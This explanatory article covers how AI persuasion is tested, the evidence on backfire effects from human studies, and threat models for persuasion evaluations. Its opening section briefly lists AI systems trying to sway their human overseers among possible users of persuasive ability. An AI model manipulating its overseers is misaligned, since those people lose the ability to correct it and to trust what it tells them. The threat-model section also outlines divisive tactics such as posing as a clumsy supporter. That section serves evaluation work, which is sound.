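# Measuring AI persuasion when influence attempts can backfire

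## What backfire means and how AI persuasion is usually tested

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people think or do. Most recent research concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which can argue with a person by text for as long as the person keeps replying. University groups and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute test how persuasive these models are because charities, political campaigns, scammers and AI systems trying to sway their human overseers could all use the same ability. A test usually produces one number, the average difference in opinion, measured right after the conversation, between people the AI tried to persuade and people it did not.

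A *backfire effect*, or *boomerang effect*, is a persuasive effect below zero, meaning that people end up further from the advocated position than they would have been without the attempt. Psychologists usually credit the term "boomerang effect" to Carl Hovland, Irving Janis and Harold Kelley, who described the effect in their 1953 book *Communication and Persuasion*. They listed conditions that make it more likely, such as weak arguments from a source the audience views badly, or a position too far from the listener's own. *Don't Be a Sucker* (Cooper and Schneider, 1948), a study of an anti-discrimination film, already had a chapter called "Boomerang". In the 1960s, the psychologist Jack Brehm explained such reversals by reactance, the motivation to restore a freedom that seems under threat.

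### The standard test

A researcher might test whether a model can raise support for the statement "The voting age should be 16" by recruiting a few thousand adults from a paid online panel. Each person reads the statement and rates their agreement from 0 (completely disagree) to 100 (completely agree). The researcher then randomly assigns each person to one of two groups. The persuasion group chats with a model instructed to argue for a voting age of 16, while the control group chats with a model about something unrelated. Everyone then rates the statement again, and the researcher compares the two groups' average second ratings. If the persuasion group averages 57 and the control group 50, the persuasive effect is 7 percentage points (pp), where one percentage point is one step on the 0 to 100 scale.

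Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) followed this outline with 76,977 adults in the UK in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Participants first passed a short writing exercise, read a consent form that mentioned a possible conversation with an AI, and received one political issue at random. They rated three statements about the issue, which makes the score less sensitive to a careless click than a single rating would be, and wrote down the reasons for their view. The model then argued for a fixed position in a conversation of two to ten turns, using one of eight approaches that ranged from storytelling to presenting many facts. Immediately afterwards, participants rated the three statements again, explained any change, answered questions about the conversation and read a debrief.

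A year later, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used nearly the same procedure for ten UK policy positions. The control group talked with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral, non-political topic, and participants did not learn whether their partner was a person or a machine. By this measure, current AI is a strong persuader. Frontier models moved opinion about 13.9 pp more than the control conversation did, and more than any expert human in the study did.

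The control group is there because ratings also change for reasons unrelated to the argument. Suppose average agreement rises from 50 to 59 in the persuasion group and from 50 to 52 in the control group. Two of the persuasion group's nine points would have come anyway, so the effect is 7 points. This correction can also turn an apparent backfire into a success. If the persuasion group falls from 50 to 48 while the control group falls from 50 to 44, the effect is +4 points, even though the people who heard the argument agreed less than before.

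Merely using a chatbot can be one of those other reasons. *DeliberationBench* (2026) gave participants a 75% chance of discussing a policy proposal with a model and a 25% chance of chatting with it about travel. Six of its twelve topics concerned relations between people and AI chatbots, so a few minutes with a chatbot on any subject might have changed the answers. Other tests have no control conversation. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), control participants watched a video unrelated to politics or, on one of the issues, browsed a blank page. The difference between groups then combines the effect of the arguments with the effect of talking to an AI.

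### Attitude, belief and behaviour

In *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey of experiments made public between January 2022 and October 2025, Noels, Rogiers and colleagues define persuasion as any intentional attempt to change a person's attitudes, beliefs or behaviour in a specified direction. A *belief* is something a person accepts as true, such as that 16-year-olds vote at lower rates than their parents. An *attitude* is a feeling or stance for or against something, such as a lower voting age. *Behaviour* is what a person does, such as signing a petition, giving money or voting. Many studies ask about *intention* instead because it is easier to measure, though people do not always do what they say they will.

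Researchers draw the line between belief and attitude in different places. Zhao, in *Testing a Dual Path Framework of the Boomerang Effect*, treats a person's view of how far the legal drinking age should be lowered as a belief, and how much they like the current drinking age as an attitude. Noels and colleagues would call both attitudes. Readers comparing two reports of backfire therefore need to check the question participants answered, since the labels alone can mislead.

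The standard test measures an attitude. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured attitude and behaviour in the same experiment. After the conversation, they asked people how much they supported a petition and offered them the chance to sign it on a separate website. Only people who entered a name and email address and pressed the final button counted as having signed.

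### Random assignment, averages and spread

*Random assignment* means that chance alone decides who gets the persuasive conversation. The two groups then differ beforehand in age, politics or stubbornness only by chance, and in a large sample those differences are small. If people chose their own conversation, those already moving towards the position might pick the persuasive one, and no later comparison could fully separate the argument's effect from the change already under way.

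A little notation shows what assignment makes it possible to learn. Each person has two possible second ratings: Y(1), the rating after a persuasive conversation, and Y(0), the rating after the control conversation. The effect on that person is

Y(1) − Y(0).

Nobody ever observes it, because each person has only one of the two conversations. The average of these differences across everybody is another matter, because the average of a difference equals the difference of the averages:

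average effect = average of [Y(1) − Y(0)] = average Y(1) − average Y(0).

Researchers estimate the first average on the right from the persuasion group and the second from the control group. By convention, the effect is positive when the persuasion group is closer to the advocated position than the control group. If the model argued *against* votes at 16 and agreement with the policy was 6 points lower in the persuasion group than in the control group, the persuasive effect is +6.

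This calculation does not strictly need the first rating, because random assignment already makes the second ratings comparable. But the first rating makes the estimate more precise. People who start at 90 tend to finish high regardless, and adjusting for the starting point in a statistical model removes much of that noise. Hackenburg and colleagues defined their effect in 2025 as the difference in average second ratings, adjusted for the first ratings.

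The *standard deviation* describes how widely scores spread around their average. If four people score 30, 40, 60 and 70, their average is 50, and they lie 20, 10, 10 and 20 points from it. The squares of those distances average 250, and the standard deviation is the square root of that, about 15.8. (Statistical software usually divides the sum of the squares by one less than the number of people, which hardly matters in a large sample.) Dividing an effect by the standard deviation gives a *standardised* effect. A five-point effect is about a third of a standard deviation among these four people, but about a sixth on an issue where opinions spread twice as widely.

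When studies use different scales, researchers standardise the results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combines results from 5-point scales, 101-point scales and yes-or-no outcomes by converting them all to Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation, with a slight correction for small samples.

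Any average from a sample is uncertain, so researchers usually report a *95% confidence interval*, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated studies. If the estimated effect is 0, an interval from −1 to +1 rules out a large average effect in either direction, but an interval from −8 to +8 still allows for a serious backfire.

Random assignment has a further limit when the treatment is a conversation. Everyone who gets a leaflet reads the same text, but a model's messages depend partly on what the participant writes. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) considers a researcher who randomly assigns people to chat with an AI to learn whether civil political conversation changes attitudes towards democratic institutions. The experiment identifies the effect of the assignment, but identifying the effect of the conversation that followed,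 or of its civility, requires further assumptions. Similarly, if a group assigned to a pushy model backfires by turning against the model's position, the assignment caused the shift, but the experiment alone doesn't show whether the pushiness did.

### Five outcomes that look alike

Reports of failed persuasion often combine results that call for different responses. The table shows results for four invented people who would rate a statement 30, 40, 60 and 70 out of 100 if no one tried to persuade them. The last column gives their average trust in the sender, also out of 100.

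| Outcome | Second ratings | Average | Persuasive effect | Trust in sender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *No attempt (for comparison)* | 30, 40, 60, 70 | 50 | – | 60 |
| No effect | 30, 40, 60, 70 | 50 | 0 | 60 |
| Weaker effect than a rival message | 33, 43, 63, 73 (rival: 38, 48, 68, 78) | 53 (rival: 58) | +3 (rival: +8) | 60 |
| Average backfire | 22, 36, 58, 68 | 46 | −4 | 60 |
| Individual backfire under a positive average | 18, 50, 72, 80 | 55 | +5 | 60 |
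| Backlash against the sender | 34, 45, 65, 76 | 55 | +5 | 40 |

A message with no effect wastes the persuader's effort but doesn't harm the cause. A message that loses to a rival can still work. In the table, it gains 3 points and the rival gains 8, so a study that compared only the two messages would report a difference of −5, which is easy to misread as a backfire. Some comparisons leave out the control group for good reason. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues compared conversations directly with written messages to find out which persuade better. That design can answer their question, but it can't show whether either format pushed people away.

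By "backfire", most people mean average backfire, which takes a control group to establish. *Testing a Dual Path Framework of the Boomerang Effect* judges a boomerang by this comparison. In the table, all four people end lower than they would have been, but the definition doesn't require that. The average would still be −4 if three people were unaffected and the fourth dropped 16 points.

In the next row, the person who would have answered 30 answers 18, while the other three move up by 10 or 12. The test result is +5, which counts as a success. The individual backfire is visible only because the table shows both possible ratings for each person, and a real study has only one of them. A participant who gave 30 before the conversation and 18 after it may have reacted against the argument, read the question differently the second time, or been careless with the slider.

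In the backlash row, all four people accept the argument to some degree but think worse of whoever made it. The opinion score is +5, the same as in the row above, and only the answers to the trust question differ. Backlash can also take other forms, such as complaints or a refusal to talk again, and it can occur alongside any of the other four outcomes.

### What an immediate average leaves out

Averaging cancels movements in opposite directions. If 700 people out of 1,000 move 10 points towards a position and 300 move 10 points away from it, the average effect is +4, the same as if all 1,000 had moved 4 points towards it. With 500 on each side, the average is 0 and the message appears to have no effect. The cancellation may not matter much to a persuader who wants to shift a national opinion poll, but it matters a good deal if the 300 are the people whose cooperation the persuader needs.

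An opinion score also doesn't directly measure how people regard the sender, so researchers have to ask about that separately. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) asks about general trust in AI before and after the conversation. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) measures how willing people are to take part in a political exchange, and how acceptable they find it, before they receive any message. It calls the possible losses a "persuasion penalty", when people learn that the aim is to persuade them, and an "AI penalty", when they learn that an AI will conduct the exchange. People who decline the exchange at that point never give a second opinion rating.

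People who leave midway cause a similar problem. To check their 2025 results, Hackenburg and colleagues filled in each missing second rating with the participant's first rating. This is a reasonable check on the average, but it records someone who left in anger as someone who did not change. Most people who drop out of an online survey probably have more mundane reasons, but researchers cannot distinguish the two groups from the ratings.

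Finally, Noels and colleagues found that nearly all experiments on persuasion by language models measured the effect immediately after exposure and that later follow-ups were rare. An immediate effect of +7 could fade within a week, hold, or grow as people forget why they distrusted the source. It could also reverse, for example when someone repeats the argument to a friend who knows the subject, or finds out who was behind the conversation. Participants in the 2026 experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues gave their second rating without knowing whether a human or an AI had persuaded them, so the rating doesn't include any reaction they might have had to finding out.

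## How often persuasion backfires: the evidence from human studies

Most of the evidence on backfire comes from people who read a text or met a campaigner, not from conversations with an AI. The largest share concerns *corrections*, short passages explaining that a claim is false. A correction is meant to persuade readers of the accurate belief, so it backfires when they end up believing the false claim more than a control group does.

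### The experiments that made backfire famous

In autumn 2005, 130 undergraduates at a Catholic university in the American Midwest read a mock news article about a speech in which President George W. Bush defended the Iraq war by pointing to the risk that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists. For some students, chosen at random, the article also included a correction, which described an official report documenting that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction just before the invasion. Nyhan and Reifler (2010), in *When Corrections Fail*, found that 64% of conservatives who read the correction believed that Iraq had had such weapons, compared with 32% of conservatives who did not read it. Among the other students, the figures were 13% with the correction and 22% without it.

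A second round in spring 2006, with 197 students, produced a similar reversal on taxes. Among conservatives, 36% of those who saw no correction agreed that Bush's tax cuts had increased government revenue, compared with 67% of those who saw one. Among other students, the correction made little difference (31% without it and 28% with it).

The same round also included a simplified version of the WMD experiment, in which the correction made conservatives *less* likely to hold the false belief. Another correction explained that Bush had limited federal funding for stem cell research without banning it. It worked on centrists and conservatives but had no clear effect on liberals, the group the researchers expected to believe in a ban, which suggests resistance rather than backfire. A fifth experiment, on a claim from Michael Moore's film *Fahrenheit 9/11*, found nothing notable and appears only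 in a footnote. In total, two of the five experiments produced a backfire, both among conservatives and neither in the sample as a whole.

The reversals were large but came from few people. Only 33 conservatives took part in the first experiment. If they split about evenly between the two versions, the 95% confidence interval for the 32-point difference runs from roughly 0 to 64 points. The interval for taxes, based on 60 conservatives, runs from about 7 to 55 points.

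The first WMD question was also complicated, asking whether Iraq had had an active programme and large stockpiles that Saddam managed to hide or destroy just before the troops arrived. A reader who has just learned that the weapons were missing might find the hiding story more plausible, without rejecting anything in the correction. Nyhan and Reifler suggest that the second version may have produced a different result because its wording was simpler. They also suggest that conservatives may have cared less about the war by 2006, or may have followed the Bush administration as it moved to other justifications. We cannot tell from five experiments on students which of these reasons explain the difference.

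### Attempts to find it again

Wood and Porter (2016), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, repeated the test on a much larger scale. In five experiments with more than 10,100 people, they corrected politicians' misleading claims on 52 issues, choosing polarised issues where a backfire seemed most likely. They concluded that none of the corrections triggered one. The psychology blog Mind Hacks, in *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), quotes their finding that corrections significantly improved beliefs on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives. An earlier draft, which the journalism site Poynter (2016) described, covered 36 issues and found one backfire, on WMD in Iraq, which disappeared with simpler wording.

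If the 52 issues were a random sample of political corrections, finding no backfires would put the true share that backfire below about 6%, with 95% confidence. Wood and Porter instead looked for issues likely to backfire, so the share among ordinary corrections may be even lower. The calculation counts only backfires large enough for the experiments to detect. Participants also answered soon after reading, so the results provide little evidence about later effects.

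People can accept a corrected fact without changing their opinion, so studies of corrections don't settle whether opinions backfire. Guess and Coppock (2018) tested opinions in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, where "backlash" means a backfire in the opinion itself. They first asked people for their views on a policy, sorted them into supporters and opponents, and then randomly assigned them to different mixtures of evidence.

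The first of their three experiments took place in June 2016, shortly after the mass shooting at a nightclub in Orlando, Florida. A nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans saw graphs suggesting that gun control reduced deaths, graphs suggesting that it didn't, or no graphs. Evidence in favour of gun control changed hardly anyone's views. Evidence against it reduced the share of gun-control supporters who wanted stricter laws by 7 or 8 percentage points, depending on the statistical model. If strong feelings about an issue were enough to cause a backfire, that share should have risen.

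The second experiment used videos for and against raising the minimum wage. It had 1,169 participants, a figure that *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020), British Journal of Political Science 50(4)* corrects by one without changing any conclusion. Compared with people who saw one video from each side, opponents of a rise who saw two favourable videos preferred a minimum wage about $0.60 higher, and supporters preferred one about $1.40 higher. Two unfavourable videos lowered the preferred wage by about $0.70 among opponents and $1.70 among supporters. All the effects keep the same direction when measured against a placebo group that watched videos about mundane details of wage law.

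The third experiment revisited a famous 1979 study in which Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave students mixed evidence on whether the death penalty deters crime. Afterwards, supporters of the death penalty reported becoming more supportive, and opponents reported becoming more opposed. Guess and Coppock adapted the materials and varied the mix of evidence they showed to 686 people. Replacing two reports against deterrence with two for it raised belief in deterrence by about one point on a seven-point scale, among both supporters and opponents.

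Across the three experiments, 23 of 24 estimates were in the direction of the evidence, and the one exception could easily be due to chance. This is weaker support than 24 independent tests would give, because the estimates come from only three samples with two outcome questions each. Some estimates are also imprecise. Evidence for gun control raised opponents' support for stricter laws by an estimated 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about −6 to +10, so a moderate backfire in that group remains possible. Some individuals in any of the groups may also have moved against the evidence, since the estimates are averages.

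Alexander Coppock later expanded the argument in a book, *Persuasion in Parallel*, which draws on original experiments, replications and reanalyses. The title refers to opposing groups moving in the same direction in response to a message. If supporters start at 80 out of 100 and opponents at 20, and a message moves both up by 5, they finish at 85 and 25. The message persuaded both groups but left the gap between them unchanged, so a persistent gap is not evidence of backfire.

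### Why some studies found backfire and others did not

In *Searching for the Backfire Effect*, Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer (2020) compared studies on both sides of the dispute. Backfire effects attributed to a threatened worldview had appeared almost exclusively in subgroups, which differed from study to study: people with the least favourable attitudes to vaccines in one, politically knowledgeable supporters of Sarah Palin in another, and Republicans with a strong interest in politics in a third. The effect also did not replicate reliably. Haglin, for example, used the same methods and vaccine questions as an earlier experiment by Nyhan and Reifler and found no backfire.

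The review also found backfires in 37% of results that relied on a single question, but in only 8% of those that combined several. Single questions tend to be noisier, which suggests that some of the backfires were just measurement error.

*The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability* (Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues, 2022) tested that idea using 21 false claims, such as that the British yeast spread Marmite is mostly meat. Participants rated their belief in each claim from 0 to 10, and those in the correction group then read why it was false. Three weeks later, everyone rated the claims again. The researchers ran the study twice, with 388 and then 532 people completing it, but randomly assigned people to the two groups only the second time.

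Many people ended up believing a corrected claim more. In the first experiment, an average of 12.7% of the correction group raised their rating of a claim by two points or more, compared with 24.0% of the control group, which received no corrections. Without the control group, the 12.7% could be mistaken for a backfire rate. In the second experiment, the figures were about 14% and 25%. (The article's text swaps these two figures, but its statistical test and conclusion show which group each belongs to.) None of the 21 claims had a significantly higher rate of such increases with a correction than without one.

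Apparent backfires were most common on claims that people in the control group rated inconsistently from one occasion to the next. Across claims, rating consistency correlated with the backfire rate at −0.61 in the first experiment and −0.73 in the second. How important a claim was to the participant made no detectable difference. Strong initial belief did not make a backfire more likely either. In the second experiment, apparent backfires were most common on the claims people had believed least, whereas a defence of cherished beliefs would produce the opposite pattern.

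A separate theory held that repeating a myth to deny it makes the myth familiar, and therefore easier to believe. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* (2020) reports a small effect of this kind in its first experiment, but the effect generally did not recur in the later ones. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* (2023) also failed to find the effect, using several questions per outcome and a follow-up after a week. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* (2023) leaves open the possibility that corrections backfire when readers have reason to be sceptical of them, because such corrections backfired in readers' written answers, though not on rating scales.

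Nyhan, who helped originate the backfire idea, had largely given it up by 2021 as an explanation for lasting false beliefs. In *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (Nyhan, 2021), he calls backfire "extremely rare in practice" and argues that journalists and other researchers had read far too much into the 2010 results. He thinks false beliefs last because corrections reach few of the people who need them, their effects fade, and politicians keep repeating the false claims. When Barack Obama released his full birth certificate in April 2011, belief that he was born in the United States rose at once, then returned to its earlier level by 2012. Researchers who missed the initial rise could have concluded that the correction never worked.

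Nyhan also describes how people can accept a fact and still protect an opinion. They may believe new figures but blame someone else for them, or decide that the source isn't trustworthy.

Newer work examines this sort of side effect. A 2026 review of health misinformation, *From emergence to amplification*, cites two earlier reviews that found no risk of backfire, as well as experiments in which fact-checks and media literacy tips made people more suspicious of all information, true or false. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* (2026) reports that short videos teaching viewers to spot manipulation had small adverse effects, which varied with context. Some viewers became less confident that they could detect manipulation, and some became more willing to share certain manipulative posts.

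### Where persuasion appears to have done harm

The record looks worse outside experiments on short texts. Between 1998 and 2004, the US Congress provided nearly $1 billion for the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign. *Effects of the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign on youths* (Hornik, Jacobsohn and colleagues, 2008) evaluated the campaign using four rounds of home interviews, with 8,117 young people in the first round and 5,126 in the last. Most analyses showed no effect. But young people who had seen more of the advertising by the third round were slightly more likely to have started using marijuana by the fourth. The association was 0.11 on a scale similar to a correlation, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.22.

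The US Government Accountability Office's review of the evaluation, quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *No Significant Effects from Exposure to Federal Antidrug Media Campaign*, reported that over the whole period, higher exposure to the campaign was associated with more young people starting marijuana in certain subgroups, including girls and the youngest teenagers. One possible explanation, suggested in an evaluation report quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *Evaluation Shows Poor Results for ONDCP Youth Antidrug Media Campaign*, is that the advertisements led teenagers to think more of their peers were using the drug.

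Nobody assigned teenagers to see the advertisements, however, and those who saw or remembered more of them may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not fully adjust for. In a study that Drug Policy Facts also quotes, Michael Slater and colleagues linked exposure to the campaign's successor, "Above the Influence", to *lower* uptake of marijuana. They noted that their evidence, like the earlier negative findings, rested on self-reports and associations. The evidence of harm is suggestive, but it does not prove that repeated messages backfire.

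The next case is stronger evidence because voters were randomly assigned. During the 2008 presidential election, supporters of Barack Obama tried to persuade Wisconsin voters with home visits, phone calls and mail. *Unresponsive and Unpersuaded* (Bailey, Hopkins and Rogers, 2016) analysed the results for 56,000 voters, concentrating on the visits. Infrequent voters assigned to a visit were less likely to answer a follow-up survey, which is itself a measurable reaction. The visits "possibly reduced" support for Obama and almost certainly did not increase it. The 2013 working paper had stated the reduction as a firm conclusion. According to The Monkey Cage's *Did a Pro-Obama Canvass Produce McCain Supporters?* (2013), the apparent loss of support was also concentrated among infrequent voters, so Obama probably lost few votes as a result.

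The missing answers are the main reason for caution about the loss of support. For example, two groups of 1,000 voters might each include 500 Obama supporters. In the group without visits, half of each side answers the survey, and support comes out at 50%. In the visited group, 50 of the 250 supporters who would have answered refuse because they are tired of politics, which leaves 200 supporters among 450 respondents, or 44%. Support seems to have fallen by almost 6 points, although nobody has changed sides. Bailey and colleagues used several statistical methods to correct for this bias, but such methods depend on assumptions about the people who didn't answer.

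In a third case, Christopher Bail and colleagues tested prolonged exposure to the other side (*Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, 2018). They surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used Twitter regularly, and offered a random part of each group $11 to follow an automated account for a month. The account reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators and organisations on the opposite side. Republicans who followed the liberal account became more conservative, by between about 0.1 and 0.6 standard deviations depending on how closely they had followed it. Democrats became slightly more liberal, but by an amount chance could explain. The Republican result is one of the better examples of backfire on average, though it concerns general ideology and not a particular claim the account was trying to establish.

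The last case involves no argument. For *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms* (2007), Wesley Schultz and colleagues left messages on the doors of about 290 Californian homes, telling residents how much electricity they used and how much their neighbours used on average. Households that had been using more than average cut their consumption by 1.22 kilowatt-hours a day, but those that had been using less increased theirs by 0.89. When the researchers added a smiling face to the messages for the second group, the increase was only 0.24, too small to distinguish from no change.

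The study had no group that received no message, and unusually thrifty households tend to drift back towards the average anyway, so the experiment cannot establish that the plain message was worse than none. Drift does not easily explain the gap between 0.89 and 0.24, though, because it should affect homes with and without the smiling face about equally.

Larger trials are more reassuring. Hunt Allcott's *Social Norms and Energy Conservation* (2011) examined experiments in which some of about 600,000 American households received regular reports comparing their energy use with their neighbours'. Even the tenth of households with the lowest previous consumption cut their use by about 0.3%. The reports also praised thrifty homes with smiling faces, so the experiments tested the version of the message changed to prevent backfire, not the plain comparison. There is still some reason for concern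 about the plain version. *Social Sampling and Expressed Attitudes* cites evidence that information about other people's energy use can backfire with conservatives while working on liberals. A 2024 replication of research on environmental appeals, *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment*, found some signs of weaker intentions among people on the left instead, and gives measurement error as a possible explanation.

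### Testing the explanations

| Study | How people met the message | Randomly assigned group without it? | Sign of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hornik and colleagues | National advertising over several years | No | More marijuana use after higher exposure, in some analyses |
| Bailey and colleagues | Uninvited visit at home | Yes | Fewer survey answers, possibly less support |
| Bail and colleagues | Paid to follow an account for a month | Yes | Republicans became more conservative |
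| Schultz and colleagues | Message left on the front door | No | Thrifty homes used more electricity |

These cases seem to differ from the corrections mainly in what else people can infer from the message. A thrifty household learns that its neighbours use more energy, and a teenager who sees many warnings about marijuana may conclude that plenty of other teenagers smoke it. Both may then simply conform to what they take to be normal. They need not feel any urge to resist, so a questionnaire about anger or distrust could miss the effect entirely. The pattern is not that facts persuade and pressure backfires. The energy study's plain message backfired even though it gave accurate figures and asked for nothing, while Guess and Coppock's minimum wage videos argued openly for one side and still worked on opponents.

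Unwanted contact is a plausible explanation for the Wisconsin result. The voters there had not asked for a visitor, whereas people in survey experiments have agreed to take part, usually for money, so those who hate being approached are likely to be missing. But the Twitter users had also accepted payment to follow an account, and some still moved away from its politics. None of the four studies randomly varied whether the contact was welcome, so we can't tell from them how much that matters.

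Repetition doesn't explain backfire in general either. It fits the drug campaign and the Twitter experiment, but the electricity messages backfired without years of exposure. Sustained contact with the other side can also persuade. In *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid regular viewers of the conservative channel Fox News to watch CNN for a month in 2020, and found that their views became more moderate. CNN mostly showed news coverage, whereas the account in the Twitter experiment passed on messages from recognisable political opponents. Guess and Coppock treat such party signals separately from information, because learning that the other party supports a policy can be a reason to oppose it. Party signals might explain why the two experiments had different results, but the experiments differ in too many other ways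 to be sure.

The remaining explanation is the setting. Field studies can record behaviour, such as marijuana use or electricity consumption, that a survey taken after reading a text cannot. They also include people who would never volunteer for research. But they don't usually find backfire either. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments and estimated that the average effect on candidate choice was about zero. Reactions can still be mixed. A North Carolina canvass described in Campaigns and Elections' *Do Campaigns Still Have the Power of Persuasion?* persuaded Black voters, while white voters reacted negatively. However, campaigns achieve nothing much more often than they lose support.

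The four cases also can't show how common harm is, since they are well known because something seemed to go wrong. Wood and Porter's 52 issues come closer to showing how often persuasion backfires, because the researchers chose them before knowing the results. Nobody has assembled a comparable set of uninvited contacts or public campaigns with harm as the main outcome.

### What to expect in a new test

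A tester studying factual argument on a political issue should expect an average effect that is positive or close to zero, among both supporters and opponents. If a backfire appears in a small subgroup or on a single question, a sensible first step is to repeat the measurement with more people and several questions, because the original backfire findings came from such subgroups and questions and most did not replicate.

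Guess and Coppock raise the objection that people might read a dry summary calmly but harden their views when they argue with an opponent. The objection matters here because AI persuaders argue back. However, the large positive effects in the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues are evidence against this being a general rule.

That expectation applies to people who have agreed to a conversation. It is a poor guide to a chatbot that messages voters uninvited, tells people what their neighbours do, or campaigns for months. In those cases, the tester needs a randomly chosen group that the chatbot never contacts, and should include people who stop responding in the results.

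## Deciding which harm the test is about

A chatbot that lowers support for a policy by 4 points has failed if its operator supports the policy, but succeeded if its operator secretly opposes it. Because the test result is −4 in both cases, a tester needs a *threat model* to interpret it, which is a statement of who might use persuasion, on whom, by what route and to what end. The threat model also determines what to measure. If the operator wants people to distrust each other, an experiment that records only opinions about the policy won't show whether the chatbot had that effect.

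### Five threat models

| Who uses the AI | What a negative reaction means | Outcome to measure | People to include | Time to cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A campaigner who wants opinion to move one way | Backfire is a cost | Opinion, then votes, signatures or donations | Everyone the campaign would contact, including people who don't reply | Until the vote or decision |
| Someone who wants division or distrust | Backfire is the aim | The gap between groups, mutual dislike, trust in institutions | Both sides of the dispute | Weeks or months of repeated exposure |
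| Someone posing as a clumsy supporter of the side they oppose | Backfire is the tool | Opinion of the cause and of its real supporters | Undecided readers and mild supporters | Until after readers learn who was behind it |
| A seller or companion service | Backlash is a cost | Trust, complaints, cancellations, continued use | Existing customers, including those who leave | Months |
| A well-meaning health or fact-checking chatbot | Backfire is the harm | The belief and the related behaviour | Believers in the false claim and people who had no doubts | Until people have had the chance to act |

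Voters who move the wrong way raise a campaign's cost for each supporter it gains. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with a language model costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. Suppose a campaign spends $3 on each voter it reaches. If 6 of every 100 voters become supporters and 1 existing supporter leaves, the campaign gains 5 supporters for $300, or $60 each. If 3 leave, it gains only 3, at $100 each, the same as with traditional methods. The campaign also gains nothing from an effect that fades before election day. Simon thinks getting people's attention is harder than persuading them, which is another reason to count the people who never reply.

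An operator who wants division doesn't need anyone to adopt a particular position. Suppose supporters of a policy rate it 70 out of 100 on average, and an equally large group of opponents rates it 30. A provocative message in favour of the policy moves supporters to 76 but backfires with opponents, who drop to 24. The gap has grown from 40 points to 52, as the operator hoped, but the overall average is still 50, so the average persuasive effect is 0.

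The operator could also widen the gap without any backfire, by sending supporters arguments for the policy and opponents arguments against it. This method is probably more dependable, since both sides in Guess and Coppock's experiments moved toward the evidence they saw. A model with a high persuasion score could therefore also be used to divide people. To measure this, the tester needs to report results for each side separately and ask participants how they feel about the other side as well as the policy. One message is unlikely to change those feelings much, so participants should see many, as they did in Christopher Bail and colleagues' month-long Twitter experiment.

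Posing as a clumsy supporter means making poor or offensive arguments for a cause in the hope that readers turn against it. The idea has some basis in theory, because Hovland, Janis and Kelley listed weak arguments and a disliked source among the conditions that make a boomerang more likely. But neither the experiments on corrections nor those on AI conversations compared this tactic with arguing openly for one's own side. Their results suggest it is the poorer choice, because frontier models that argued openly were highly persuasive and Wood and Porter found no backfires. However, Wood and Porter wanted their corrections to work, and a deliberately bad message might backfire more often.

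A fair comparison would randomly assign people to read messages from the false supporter, an open opponent or neither. If support for the cause averages 50 among people who read neither, 47 after the false supporter and 42 after the open opponent, then posing as a supporter reduces support, but arguing openly reduces it more. Participants should also rate the cause's genuine supporters, because the false supporter is also meant to damage their reputation. They should then answer the same questions again after learning who wrote the messages, because finding out could turn them against the operator.

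A seller or companion service depends on people coming back. Suppose a pushy chatbot sells an upgrade to 120 of every 1,000 customers and a milder one sells it to 100, but the pushy one also causes 30 more customers to cancel their subscriptions. If the upgrade brings in $20 and a subscription is worth $200, the company gains $400 from the pushy chatbot's extra sales and loses $6,000 from the extra cancellations. A company that stopped measuring at the end of the sales conversation would have chosen the pushy chatbot.

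Backlash partly protects customers, because people who resent the pressure can leave. High trust alone is not reassuring, since a service that manipulates people without their noticing may keep their trust for years. The loneliest users of a companion app may find it hardest to leave, so testers should report results for this group separately.

A health or fact-checking chatbot can do harm even though its operator means well. If a million people consult it about a vaccine and this lowers uptake by 0.5 percentage points, 5,000 fewer people get vaccinated. Few experiments could detect an effect this small. If about 70% of people would get vaccinated anyway, a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus half a point requires about 65,000 people in each group. The harm can also extend beyond the vaccine in question. In some experiments, fact-checks made people more suspicious of true information,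 which is a reason to ask participants about health advice in general and to include people who had no doubts before the conversation.

### Harm from the process and harm from the outcome

Some influence is objectionable even if it changes nobody's mind. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, separate *process harm* from *outcome harm*. They define manipulation as influence that deliberately gets around a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts, whereas rational persuasion offers facts and reasons that the person can examine and reject. Manipulation always causes process harm, because it fails to respect the person's capacity to decide. It causes outcome harm only if it changes the person's beliefs or behaviour in a way that is against their interests.

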